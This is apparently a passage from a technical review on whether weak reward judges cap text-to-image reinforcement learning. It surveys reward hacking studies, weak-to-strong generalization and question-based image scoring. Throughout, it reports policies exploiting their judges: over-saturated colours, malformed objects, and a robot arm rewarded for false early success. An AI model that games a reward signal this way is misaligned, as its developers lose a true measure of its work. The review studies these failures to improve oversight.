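Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such behaviour more systematically. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both reads and draws pictures, with one judge at a time and tracked how several others scored it. The judges were HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt.

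Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and consistency with the prompt. The colours became over-saturated, and the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Policies trained on the detector or ORM matched prompts better but lost aesthetic quality, and they produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. All the policies produced malformed things, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

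Hong and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 and the detector together. This gave steadier gains, but the saturated colours and malformed objects remained. The sum of the judges' scores can differ between two pictures only if at least one judge scores them differently, so combining judges helps when one detects a flaw that another misses, but not when they all miss it.

The same judge can also improve one policy and harm another. On WISE, a benchmark where GPT-4o grades pictures for prompts that require general knowledge, training on HPSv2 raised the smaller Janus-Pro's consistency score from 0.24 to 0.30 but lowered the larger model's from 0.43 to 0.42. A ceiling could produce this pattern, because a judge would improve a policy worse than itself and worsen a better one. But the drop is small, and WISE doesn't focus on binding. Training the larger model on HPSv2 and the detector together raised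 its score to 0.48, higher than training on either one alone.

### Judges that miss a difference and judges that get it backwards

The ceiling argument assumes that the judge can't detect swaps. But a judge can do worse and score the wrong picture higher. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one well-formed and one malformed for the same prompt, and counted how often each judge scored the malformed one higher.

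| Judge | Well-formed picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The detector tied on 71% of the pairs and was right on 46 of the remaining 59. HPSv2 never tied and was wrong almost half the time. Counting a tie as half right makes them look about equally bad, with 58% for the detector and 53% for HPSv2.

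In the idealised calculation, giving a good and a bad picture the same score leaves their relative odds unchanged, but with β at 0.05, scoring the bad picture just 0.1 higher multiplies its relative odds by about seven. In practice ties can also do harm, since the policy trained on the detector drew malformed objects too. A tied score does nothing to oppose a change that comes with some other improvement.

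Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that used the camera frames to label the task complete (1) or incomplete (0). The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs. The judge tended to report success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

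On clips from expert demonstrations of this task, the judge accepted 5.3% of the unfinished attempts and 0.6% of the finished ones, so its Youden's J was slightly below zero. The judge also gave a verdict at every time step, which made the problem worse because the policy could collect the same false reward repeatedly. In the main experiments, the judge gave one verdict at the end of each attempt. Policies trained that way solved some tasks, but much less often than policies trained on the true reward.

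The judge failed differently on other tasks. When the arm had to pull a box with a stick, the judge rejected every clip, finished or not, which gives a policy nothing to learn from. When the arm had to move a can, the judge accepted all the finished clips and 26% of the unfinished ones. The judge was fairly informative on this task, with a J of 0.74, but the policy trained with it still struggled.

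Gumbsch and colleagues then improved the judge without changing its weights. A second vision-language model repeatedly rewrote the task instruction, and they kept the version that best stopped the judge from accepting unfinished clips. For the can, the false positive rate fell from 26% to zero, while the true positive rate fell from 100% to 69%. The policy learned better as a result. In another assembly task, the new instruction reduced the false positive rate from 1.4% to zero but increased the share of finished clips the judge missed from 67% to 93%. That policy also learned better, which suggests that a false acceptance can harm learning far more than a missed success.

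Some of the new instructions misdescribed the scene. One called a blue stick red, which apparently matched what the judge perceived. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, a policy trained with the reworded judge did about as well as one trained with the true reward. These policies also learned from expert demonstrations, so their success didn't come from the judge alone. Still, any limit a judge sets depends partly on its instructions, which a developer can easily change.

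### What the policy already knows

The limit in the formula also depends on the untrained policy, and it can be far above the judge's own accuracy. Suppose the untrained policy draws the correct picture 45% of the time, the swapped one 5% and an incomplete one 50%. A judge that can't detect swaps rates the correct and swapped pictures equally highly. But 90% of the pictures it rates highest are correct, so training can bring the policy close to 90%. The policy would then bind colours much more reliably than its judge, which is at chance. Training would only have removed the incomplete pictures, leaving the nine-to-one ratio of correct to swapped pictures unchanged, so the policy would not have learned to bind colours from the judge.

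For unusual prompts, the policy can start out more likely to draw the wrong picture. If the prompt is "a purple banana and a yellow plum", a policy trained on images where bananas are mostly yellow may usually draw a yellow banana and a purple plum. Training on the blind judge would then make complete pictures more common, but most of them would still have the colors swapped.

The formula also leaves out what a policy learns from other prompts, and such learning helped Zhang and Liu's generator with spatial prompts it had not trained on. The ceiling argument therefore applies fully only when the judge misses a distinction everywhere. Many judges miss a distinction in some cases but not others. For example, the small generative models that Sbrolli and colleagues tested could bind colours to household objects but mostly failed with three geometric solids.

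### Penalties for known hacks

Developers can respond to reward hacking by identifying what the policy exploits and penalising it. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried this on FLUX.2-dev, a large open image generator, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. When they trained the model on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

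They first added two checklists of yes-or-no questions, which the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answered about each picture. One checks that the requested content is present and correct. The other checks for unwanted content, such as the extra person behind the snowball, and applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. With both checklists, the grader (Gemini 3.5 Flash) preferred the trained model to the untrained one 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.7% with the preference reward alone.

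Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best model and found two recurring hacks. The policy added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt named another style. They wrote questions to detect each hack, and the same Qwen model answered them. To detect the drift, Qwen compared the policy's image with one the untrained model had generated from the same prompt.

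The detectors work as a veto. If *z* is a picture's normalised preference score and *v* is 1 when a detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise, the preference score becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0)$$

The veto removes any positive preference score from a picture with a hack, but it doesn't reward a picture for having none. When Ban and colleagues added a reward for passing the detectors, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto, probably because the reward gave the policy another score to exploit.

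But 63.5% is no better than the 64.2% that the model reached without detectors. The detectors seem to have changed what the model was good at. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, but the model had more clear losses overall (234, up from 204). A model made by averaging the weights of the two reached 66.0%. In blind comparisons by users of the Arena leaderboard, the averaged model scored 1,202 points and the original 1,133. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

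Hong and colleagues' penalty for malformed objects had a clearer effect. They used about 200 labelled pictures to tune an instruction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which then scored each picture for visible defects. Adding this score to HPSv2 raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality.

These penalties are consistent with the ceiling argument, because they work by adding a distinction that the original scores lacked. Someone has to notice the hack first, and then a model has to detect it reliably. Ban and colleagues targeted two hacks, and swapped attributes were not one of them. A detector for swaps would have been another question to the same Qwen model that answers the checklists, so it would have missed many of the swaps that the checklists miss. The veto also cancels only the preference score, so a picture with swapped attributes that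 passes the checklist keeps its reward for matching the prompt even if vetoed.

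## The view that a strong student can outgrow a weak judge

A pretrained model has learned a lot before a judge scores its work, but the ceiling argument treats the judge as the model's only source of information about which pictures are right. If the model can already keep track of which object is red, a weak judge may only need to show it what the task is. The main evidence for this view comes from weak-to-strong generalization, where students outperform the supervisors that labelled their training data.

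### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the effect its name. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used small language models as stand-ins for the people. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples.
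2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose a supervisor labels 60% of pictures correctly, a student trained on its labels gets 75% right, and the same student trained on correct answers gets 90% right. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor's score and its own best score, or half the gap. A student that reproduced every label, mistakes included, would recover nothing. The formula doesn't include how well the student did the task before training, so a high value doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the labels.

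The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to train them spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
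| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each trained on the previous one's labels |
| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot answer people prefer) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings: about 10 to 20 points more |

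The confidence term reinforces the student's own confident answers, even where they contradict the labels. It helped most when the student was far larger than the supervisor. On some tasks it had no effect or made the student worse.

Reward modelling matters most here because a reward model is a judge. A developer with a weak judge could train a stronger vision-language model on its labels and then use the stronger model to score the policy. The chatbot result suggests this might recover little of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent the comparison between two answers in a way that training can easily bring out. The gain from extra training on unrated conversations fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy also rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it began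 to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### Mistakes the student can't copy

With unlimited data and enough capacity, a student would copy all of its supervisor's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did, even though a larger model can fit more complicated patterns.

They also varied how easy the mistakes were to copy. In one test on science questions, the supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it improved very little on them. When the labels had the same number of errors, but placed at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without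 the confidence term, and from about 80% to 5% with it.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. Let *y*(*x*) be the true score of picture *x*, *w*(*x*) the weak judge's score and *s*(*x*) the trained student's score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(w-y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

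In words, the student's error is at most the judge's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the judge's average squared error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that averaging any two of them gives another function in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
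- The true scoring function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the judge's scores over all pictures, not just over a sample.

The proof is geometric. The student's function is the point in the set nearest to the judge's function. Because the set is convex, the lines from that point to the judge and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. If the truth lies slightly outside the set, or the sample is finite, the bound gains error terms, which shrink as the set comes closer to containing the truth and as the sample grows. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to the usual loss for classifiers. They also prove a similar bound for weighted averages of several students, without assuming that the set is convex.

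The theorem is discouraging for a judge that ignores binding. Suppose the student has two perfect features: a presence feature, which is 1 when both objects and both colours are in the picture, and a binding feature, which is 1 when each colour is on the right object. The binding feature is the truth, but the judge's score is the presence feature, since the judge accepts correct and swapped pictures alike. The student can match that score exactly by using only the presence feature, so it can learn to ignore binding even though it has a perfect feature for it. Its disagreement with the judge is then zero, and so is the gain.

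### Correcting labels from neighbouring cases

A student may also fail to copy a mistake because similar examples have correct labels. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show that this works when many of the wrongly labelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. To repeat the supervisor's mistake on one example, the student would then also have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong.

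They tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gave no label. Among the reviews it labelled, it mislabelled 11% of the negative ones and 33% of the positive ones. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained text model, and paraphrases of a review counted as its neighbours. In the worst of five runs, the student mislabelled 4% of the negative reviews and 35% of the positive ones. So it corrected labels only for the negative reviews, where the measured links between wrongly and correctly labelled examples were also much stronger. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, the student mislabelled 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones.

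The choice of student mattered because a bag-of-words student can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and so reproduce the rule exactly.

For binding, neighbouring examples are likely to mislead the student. Lang and colleagues assume that examples fall into groups with a single true label, and that the supervisor labels more than half of each group correctly. If the swapped pictures form their own group, a judge that accepts nearly all of them fails this condition. If the group is all wrong pictures, the incomplete ones may provide enough correct labels. But a swapped picture looks far more like a correct picture than like one with a missing sphere, so a student that gives similar-looking pictures the same answer would extend the judge's "yes" from correct pictures to swapped ones. For the student to correct the judge, its own representation would have to place a swapped cube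 and sphere closer to other binding errors than to correct pictures, and the judge would have to label some of those errors correctly.

### Features the supervisor lacks

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in simple mathematical models, a student can beat its supervisor in three ways.

- The student can smooth out noise. A supervisor that fitted its own training data too closely has absorbed some of the noise in that data. A student with a stronger penalty on large weights can remove part of it. If the supervisor's penalty was already at the best level or above it, a student with the same kind of penalty never wins.
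- The student can have a better-shaped penalty. Pretraining may have shown it which directions in the data are useful, so that it penalises those less. If they match the task well enough, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty.
- The student can combine an easy skill from the supervisor with a hard skill from pretraining. Moniri and Hassani's example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The supervisor can teach vocabulary and grammar, and the student already knows how to reason.

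Smoothing out noise won't help much with binding, since a judge that ignores binding makes the same mistake every time. Combining skills is more promising, because a judge could teach the student to check for the requested objects while the student uses its own ability to tell which object is which colour. But the proof covers only one training step, after which the student's weights are aligned with both skills. Moniri and Hassani note that long training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard skill.

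*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses longer training. Its examples have easy cues, hard cues or both, much as a photograph of a dog might show its face, its tail or both. The weak model can't use the hard cues, so it guesses when an example has only those. Its labels are usually right when an example has both cues, and if there are enough such examples, the student can learn the hard cues from them and use them on other examples. With plentiful data, the student's error on new examples came close to zero while it still disagreed with many of its training labels. In simulations, training the student until it matched all the labels removed nearly all the benefit.

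Binding could have such overlapping cues. A judge that ignores binding may still reject a purple banana beside a yellow plum because it has learned that bananas are usually yellow. Its labels for pictures of fruit are then right. A student could learn from them to check each object's colour and then do the same for cubes and spheres, but it could also learn only that bananas should be yellow. A judge that accepts every picture of cubes and spheres gives a consistent wrong answer that the student can learn, whereas the weak model in the proof guesses at random.

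### Which supervisors teach well

If gains come from mistakes that the student doesn't copy, a supervisor should be more useful when its mistakes differ from the student's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. They measured similarity by how much more often two models gave the same answers than independent models of the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%.

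The more similar the student and supervisor were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected the accuracy gap between the two models. After accounting for that gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after training, while their supervisors were at 79.2%. Training on correct answers gave 86.3%, so the students closed a little under half the gap between their supervisors and that result.

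Goel and colleagues also found that students trained by a weak supervisor were right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. The weakly trained students must have drawn on their own knowledge there. They were right on 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right, so they had learned from it too.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of what makes a supervisor useful, for students that learn a linear function with squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out:

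$$\text{supervisor's error} = E_{\text{inherited}} + E_{\text{filtered}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{inherited}}$$

Here *A* is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. Suppose *A* is zero and there are two judges. Judge P has an error of 0.10, all of it from ignoring binding in a way that the student can reproduce. Judge Q has an error of 0.20, but the student can reproduce only 0.04 of it. Judge P has half judge Q's error, yet its student ends with an error of 0.10, while judge Q's student ends with 0.04.

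A developer can't find the better judge by running both on unlabelled pictures alone. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the pictures, the judges' scores and the trained students are identical, but the better weighting of the judges differs. Comparing judges also doesn't reveal a mistake they all make, because it causes no disagreement. Some correctly labelled examples solve the problem, and the number needed depends on the number of candidate judges, not the size of the student's representation. For colour swaps, a developer could easily produce such examples by rendering scenes from a known layout.

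### Weak supervision of reasoning

A student trained on whole solutions to mathematics problems imitates the many decisions in each one, whereas a yes-or-no label contains only one decision. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, found that plain imitation of whole solutions worked poorly. Llama2-70b, supervised by the much smaller Gemma-2b, scored 10.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Gemma-2b itself scored 11.6%. The difference is only eight of 500 problems, so it shows that imitation failed to help but not that it did harm.

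On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the supervisor scored 25.2% and the student trained on its solutions scored 29.0%, which counts as weak-to-strong generalization. But the same student scored 56.5% with no training when its prompt included just four of the supervisor's solutions as examples. Training the student to imitate the supervisor had suppressed an ability it already had.

Yang and colleagues then trained only on problems where the supervisor and the prompted student reached the same final answer. Accuracy was between 56% and 60%, depending on whose solutions they used, so most of the improvement over imitation came from avoiding the damage. In a second stage, the student solved each problem several times and treated its most common answer as correct if it appeared often enough. It then learned to prefer solutions that reached that answer over ones that didn't, including the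 supervisor's mistaken solutions. This raised accuracy from 56.0% to 64.5%. On MATH, one version of this stage raised accuracy from 14.2% to 16.0%, but another lowered it to 11.6%.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* reports better results with long written-out reasoning. The supervisors were small models already trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The table gives MATH scores for a 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% when trained directly with reinforcement learning.

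| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Student trained on all solutions | Student trained only on solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |

With the larger supervisor, the student recovered 58% of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's headline figure of 94% comes from solutions filtered using the true answers, which a weak judge wouldn't have. With the smaller supervisor and no filter, the student beat its supervisor by 20 points and recovered 41% of the gap, but finished 8 points below its own starting score.

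Yang and colleagues filtered by agreement, which doesn't require knowing the true answers. This works because two models rarely reach the same wrong number by different reasoning. But a swapped picture has only two possible answers, and if the student and the judge both ignore binding, they will agree on the wrong one.

### Does the student already bind?

Whether weak supervision works depends on what the student can already do. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models have internal mechanisms for binding. The models use an object's location as an index that links its features, whatever those features are, and many binding errors result from failures of this indexing. Training could build on this ability, but nobody has shown that a weak judge's labels would make the indexing more reliable.

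*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) suggests why the machinery fails. It compared the internal representations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two idealised patterns. In one, the model represents red the same way whichever object is red. In the other, every combination, such as "red cube", has its own representation. The model's representations correlated at 0.93 with the shared-feature pattern and at 0.63 with the other. Sharing features is efficient, but the model then needs another way to track which object each feature belongs to.

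The answer depends on the scene. In Sbrolli and colleagues' tests, models like this one could bind colours to two household objects but mostly failed with three geometric solids. The household scenes are therefore a fair test of whether a weak judge can bring out an existing skill, while in the geometric scenes there may be little skill to bring out. The skill also varies between generators. In Jeong and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium bound colours far more often than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

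### Is ignoring binding easy to copy?

The judge's error is probably easy for the student to copy. A student that can bind colours to objects can also ignore binding and check only that the right objects and colours are present. This closely resembles the science-question test in which the supervisor used a subset of the student's features and the student barely improved. The error also follows a single rule that covers every swapped picture, unlike the scattered mistakes of a small language model.

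The labels teach the rule more strongly when swapped pictures are more common. If 5% of the training pictures are swapped, a student that binds perfectly still matches the judge on the other 95%, and its pretraining may outweigh the few wrong labels, especially if training stops early. If 30% are swapped, the student gains a large reward by ignoring binding. With no swapped pictures, binding and ignoring it fit the labels equally well, so the result depends on the student's existing tendencies. Removing swapped pictures from the training set would help, but the judge can't identify them, so this would require another source of exact labels, such as rendered scenes.

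The confidence term could help a student that already rejects swaps confidently. For a student that is confidently wrong, it would reinforce the mistake.

### Do the judge and student share the flaw?

Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. When nine models judged answers to hard exam questions, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

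These results are for text and don't show how similar different models' binding errors are. But there is some reason to expect a shared flaw. Reward models built on CLIP inherited its weakness with spatial relations, and two vision-language models trained on similar captioned photographs may both have been able to learn from them with little binding. A generator's errors may overlap less with a judge's, since the two do different tasks. A developer could measure the overlap by checking whether the student and the judge fail on the same swapped pictures.

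### What changes in the training loop

Burns and colleagues studied only imitation, including for reward models, and did not use their reward models to train a policy. For a policy that already binds, training on a judge's scores can be less harmful than training on its labels. A student trained on labels is penalized each time it correctly rejects a swapped picture that the judge accepted, but the policy is not penalized for its correct pictures, because a judge that ignores binding gives them full marks. However, the policy doesn't benefit in the same way from being unable to fit the judge's mistakes. It can exploit them by finding some kind of picture that the judge overrates, without learning in general when the judge is wrong.

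### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published test of weak-to-strong generalization on binding errors in vision-language models. In the nearest experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a classifier built on DINO, a much stronger image model. The student recovered 40% to 60% of the gap. This shows that the effect isn't limited to language, but naming what is in a picture doesn't require binding.

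A direct test would require fairly few resources. A researcher could render thousands of two-object scenes, pair them with captions, and get labels from a judge that rejects incomplete pictures but can't separate correct from swapped ones. One student should already bind well in such scenes, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B does with household objects, and the other should not, like most contrastive models. The researcher would train both on the judge's labels, with swapped pictures making up none, 5% or 30% of the data. A further group of students would train on labels with the same number of errors placed at random.

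The researcher should report each student's Youden's J on correct and swapped pictures alone, measured before, during and after training, with objects that were not in the training set. The judge's J is zero, so a student that starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.5 has done better than its judge, but training has made it worse. Only a rise above 0.8 would mean that the weak labels had improved its binding. The researcher could then use the best of these students to score a generator's pictures, and check whether the generator's swap errors fall further than they do with the original judge.

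## The view that simple sub-questions are enough

A judge that gives the correct and the swapped picture the same score might still answer correctly when asked only what colour the cube is. The third view starts from this possibility. A language model splits the prompt into small questions, the judge answers each one from the picture, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a reward. To train a policy well, the judge must answer the small questions accurately, the questions must cover everything in the prompt, and the rule must score wrong pictures clearly below right ones.

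### Where the idea comes from

Amplification is a general version of this idea from research on overseeing AI. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer in one step, so that its copies can answer harder pieces in the next round. The method assumes that people can break a hard judgment into pieces that a weak judge gets right. Image scoring usually uses only the splitting and combining, and the combined verdict trains the policy rather than the judge.

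Question-based scoring of pictures has a separate origin, in methods for checking whether a written summary is accurate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, adapted these to generated images:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", it asks "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?"
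2. A text-only model answers the questions from the prompt alone. Questions on which it disagrees with GPT-3 are dropped.
3. A visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share it gets right.

This score correlated at 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIP's similarity score. But the two scores came from different models as well as different methods, so the gap doesn't show how much the splitting contributed.

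TIFA treats its questions as unrelated, even when one only makes sense if the answer to another is yes. If the picture has no sphere, "is the sphere blue?" has no sensible answer, but a judge may still say yes. Later in 2023, Jaemin Cho and colleagues addressed this with the Davidsonian Scene Graph, which arranges the questions by dependency. If the answer to "is there a sphere?" is no, the question about its colour counts as failed. Each question should also test only one thing, without duplicating another.

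### Five questions about a cube and a sphere

For "a red cube left of a blue sphere", such a method would produce five questions. The table gives the true answers for the three example pictures. If an object is missing, the questions that depend on it count as failed.

| Question | Correct | Swapped | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a sphere? | Yes | Yes | No |
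| Is the cube red? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the sphere blue? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the cube left of the sphere? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average (yes = 1, no = 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the judge answers each question correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and a picture passes only if all five answers are yes. Then

$$P(\text{correct picture passes}) = 0.95^5 \approx 0.77, \qquad P(\text{swapped picture passes}) = 0.95^3 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.002$$

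The judge would wrongly reject almost a quarter of the correct pictures, but it would accept only one swapped picture in 500, because accepting one requires two separate mistakes.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that detects red and blue but not which object has which colour will tend to get both colour questions wrong together. If it wrongly accepts both half the time, the swapped picture passes with probability 0.95³ × 0.5, or 43%, and Youden's J falls from 0.77 to 0.34. If it always accepts both, splitting the prompt does not help it detect swaps.

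### How to combine the answers

Even if the judge answers every sub-question correctly, the rule for combining the answers matters. An average gives the swapped picture 0.6, because it passes three of the five sub-questions, while a product gives it 0. When the starting policy draws 30% correct, 30% swapped and 40% incomplete pictures and β is 0.5, the optimal policy under the average draws correct pictures 54% of the time and swapped ones 24%. Under the product, it draws correct pictures 76% of the time and swapped ones 10%.

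On the other hand, an average still gives feedback when none of the pictures in a group is right, which is common on hard prompts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, make this argument formally. Let *K* be the number of questions and *q*ₖ the probability that the policy's picture satisfies exactly *k* of them. Among pairs of pictures that satisfy different numbers of questions, an all-or-nothing reward puts this share in the right order:

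$$\frac{2\,q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

For the example policy this is 64%, whereas the average orders every pair correctly. However, the proof assumes perfect answers and defines quality as the number of satisfied questions. By that definition the swapped picture is better than the incomplete one, so in a group that contains only those two kinds, averaging trains the policy to draw more swaps. That may help if the policy first learns to draw both objects and later learns to colour them properly, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will learn to colour them properly.

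*AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the answers about content and the answers about visual quality separately, then takes the square root of the product of the two averages. Under this rule, a swapped picture that looks flawless gets √(0.6 × 1) = 0.77, more than the 0.71 for a correct picture with a quality score of 0.5. *CompAlign* (Wan and Chang, 2025) uses one question per object, covering its presence, attribute and position together, so the swapped picture fails both questions and gets zero. But it counts any picture that scores above 0.5 as a success, so a picture with two of three objects right counts the same as a perfect one.

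*LatentUM* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest rule, multiplying the probabilities that the judge assigns to the right answers so that a picture earns a high reward only if it meets every requirement. Multiplying probabilities doesn't fully remove partial credit, though, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If the judge gives every true answer a probability of 0.95, the swapped picture scores about 0.002 and the incomplete one about 0.0001. In a group with one of each, these would become advantages of about +1 and −1.

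### What splitting leaves unsolved

Answering "Is the cube red?" still requires binding when the picture also contains a sphere, because the judge has to take the colour from the right object. Judges are generally more accurate about scenes with a single object, but asking about one object doesn't remove the other from the picture. Splitting a caption into sub-questions can only recover the accuracy that a judge loses by combining facts. In tests by Gandhi and colleagues, combining facts lowered most models' accuracy by only a few points on captions with objects, attributes and relations.

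Separate questions can also refer to different objects. Suppose a picture shows a blue cube to the left of a blue sphere and a red cube to its right. A judge could truthfully say that there is a red cube and that there is a cube left of the sphere, although no red cube is left of the sphere. In logical terms, the prompt uses one variable for the cube, and splitting it produces two:

$$\exists c\,[\text{Cube}(c) \land \text{Red}(c)] \;\land\; \exists c'\,[\text{Cube}(c') \land \text{LeftOf}(c', s)]$$

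This formula doesn't require *c* and *c*′ to be the same cube. A crop or a box around one cube would specify which cube the questions are about, but something would have to place that crop or box.

People are harder to identify in a simple question than cubes are. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) gave the Davidsonian method a prompt in which someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily. The method's questions included "is the someone talking angrily?" and "is the someone talking on the phone?" If the picture shows two people, neither question specifies which one it is about.

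The language model can also leave out a requirement. If no question checks whether the sphere is blue, a red cube left of a red sphere passes every remaining question. TIFA's filter removes questions that don't follow from the prompt, but it can't detect missing ones. Requesting more questions helps only up to a point. In a test by Liu and colleagues, the average error in a picture's overall score was 0.083 with at most 10 questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. With too many, the model repeated questions or invented requirements. For "a red apple is placed on a table", it generated questions about whether the apple was a fruit and whether it was round. Each such question reduces the weight of the relevant ones in the average.

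### The same judge with and without sub-questions

A fair test of splitting keeps the judge the same and changes only the questions. Lin and colleagues introduced VQAScore, the usual whole-prompt alternative. It gives the judge the question "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", with the prompt in place of {text}, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. They compared it with three question-based methods, TIFA, the Davidsonian method and VQ2, using three judges. They counted a Winoground item as passed only if every match was right, which random scores achieve 16.7% of the time.

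| Judge | VQAScore | TIFA | VQ2 | Davidsonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 28.5% | 14.5% | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 29.8% | 15.5% | 10.0% | 15.5% |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 9.8% |

Asking about the whole prompt was far better with every judge, and all the question-based methods were below chance. This is a serious result against the third view, but several things besides splitting the prompt contributed to it. TIFA and the Davidsonian method use definite answers rather than probabilities, so two captions can easily tie, and a tie does not count as a pass. Some of the questions were nonsensical. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose right answer was no. At that rate, a picture with swapped colours would pass two colour questions 64% of the time even if the errors were independent.

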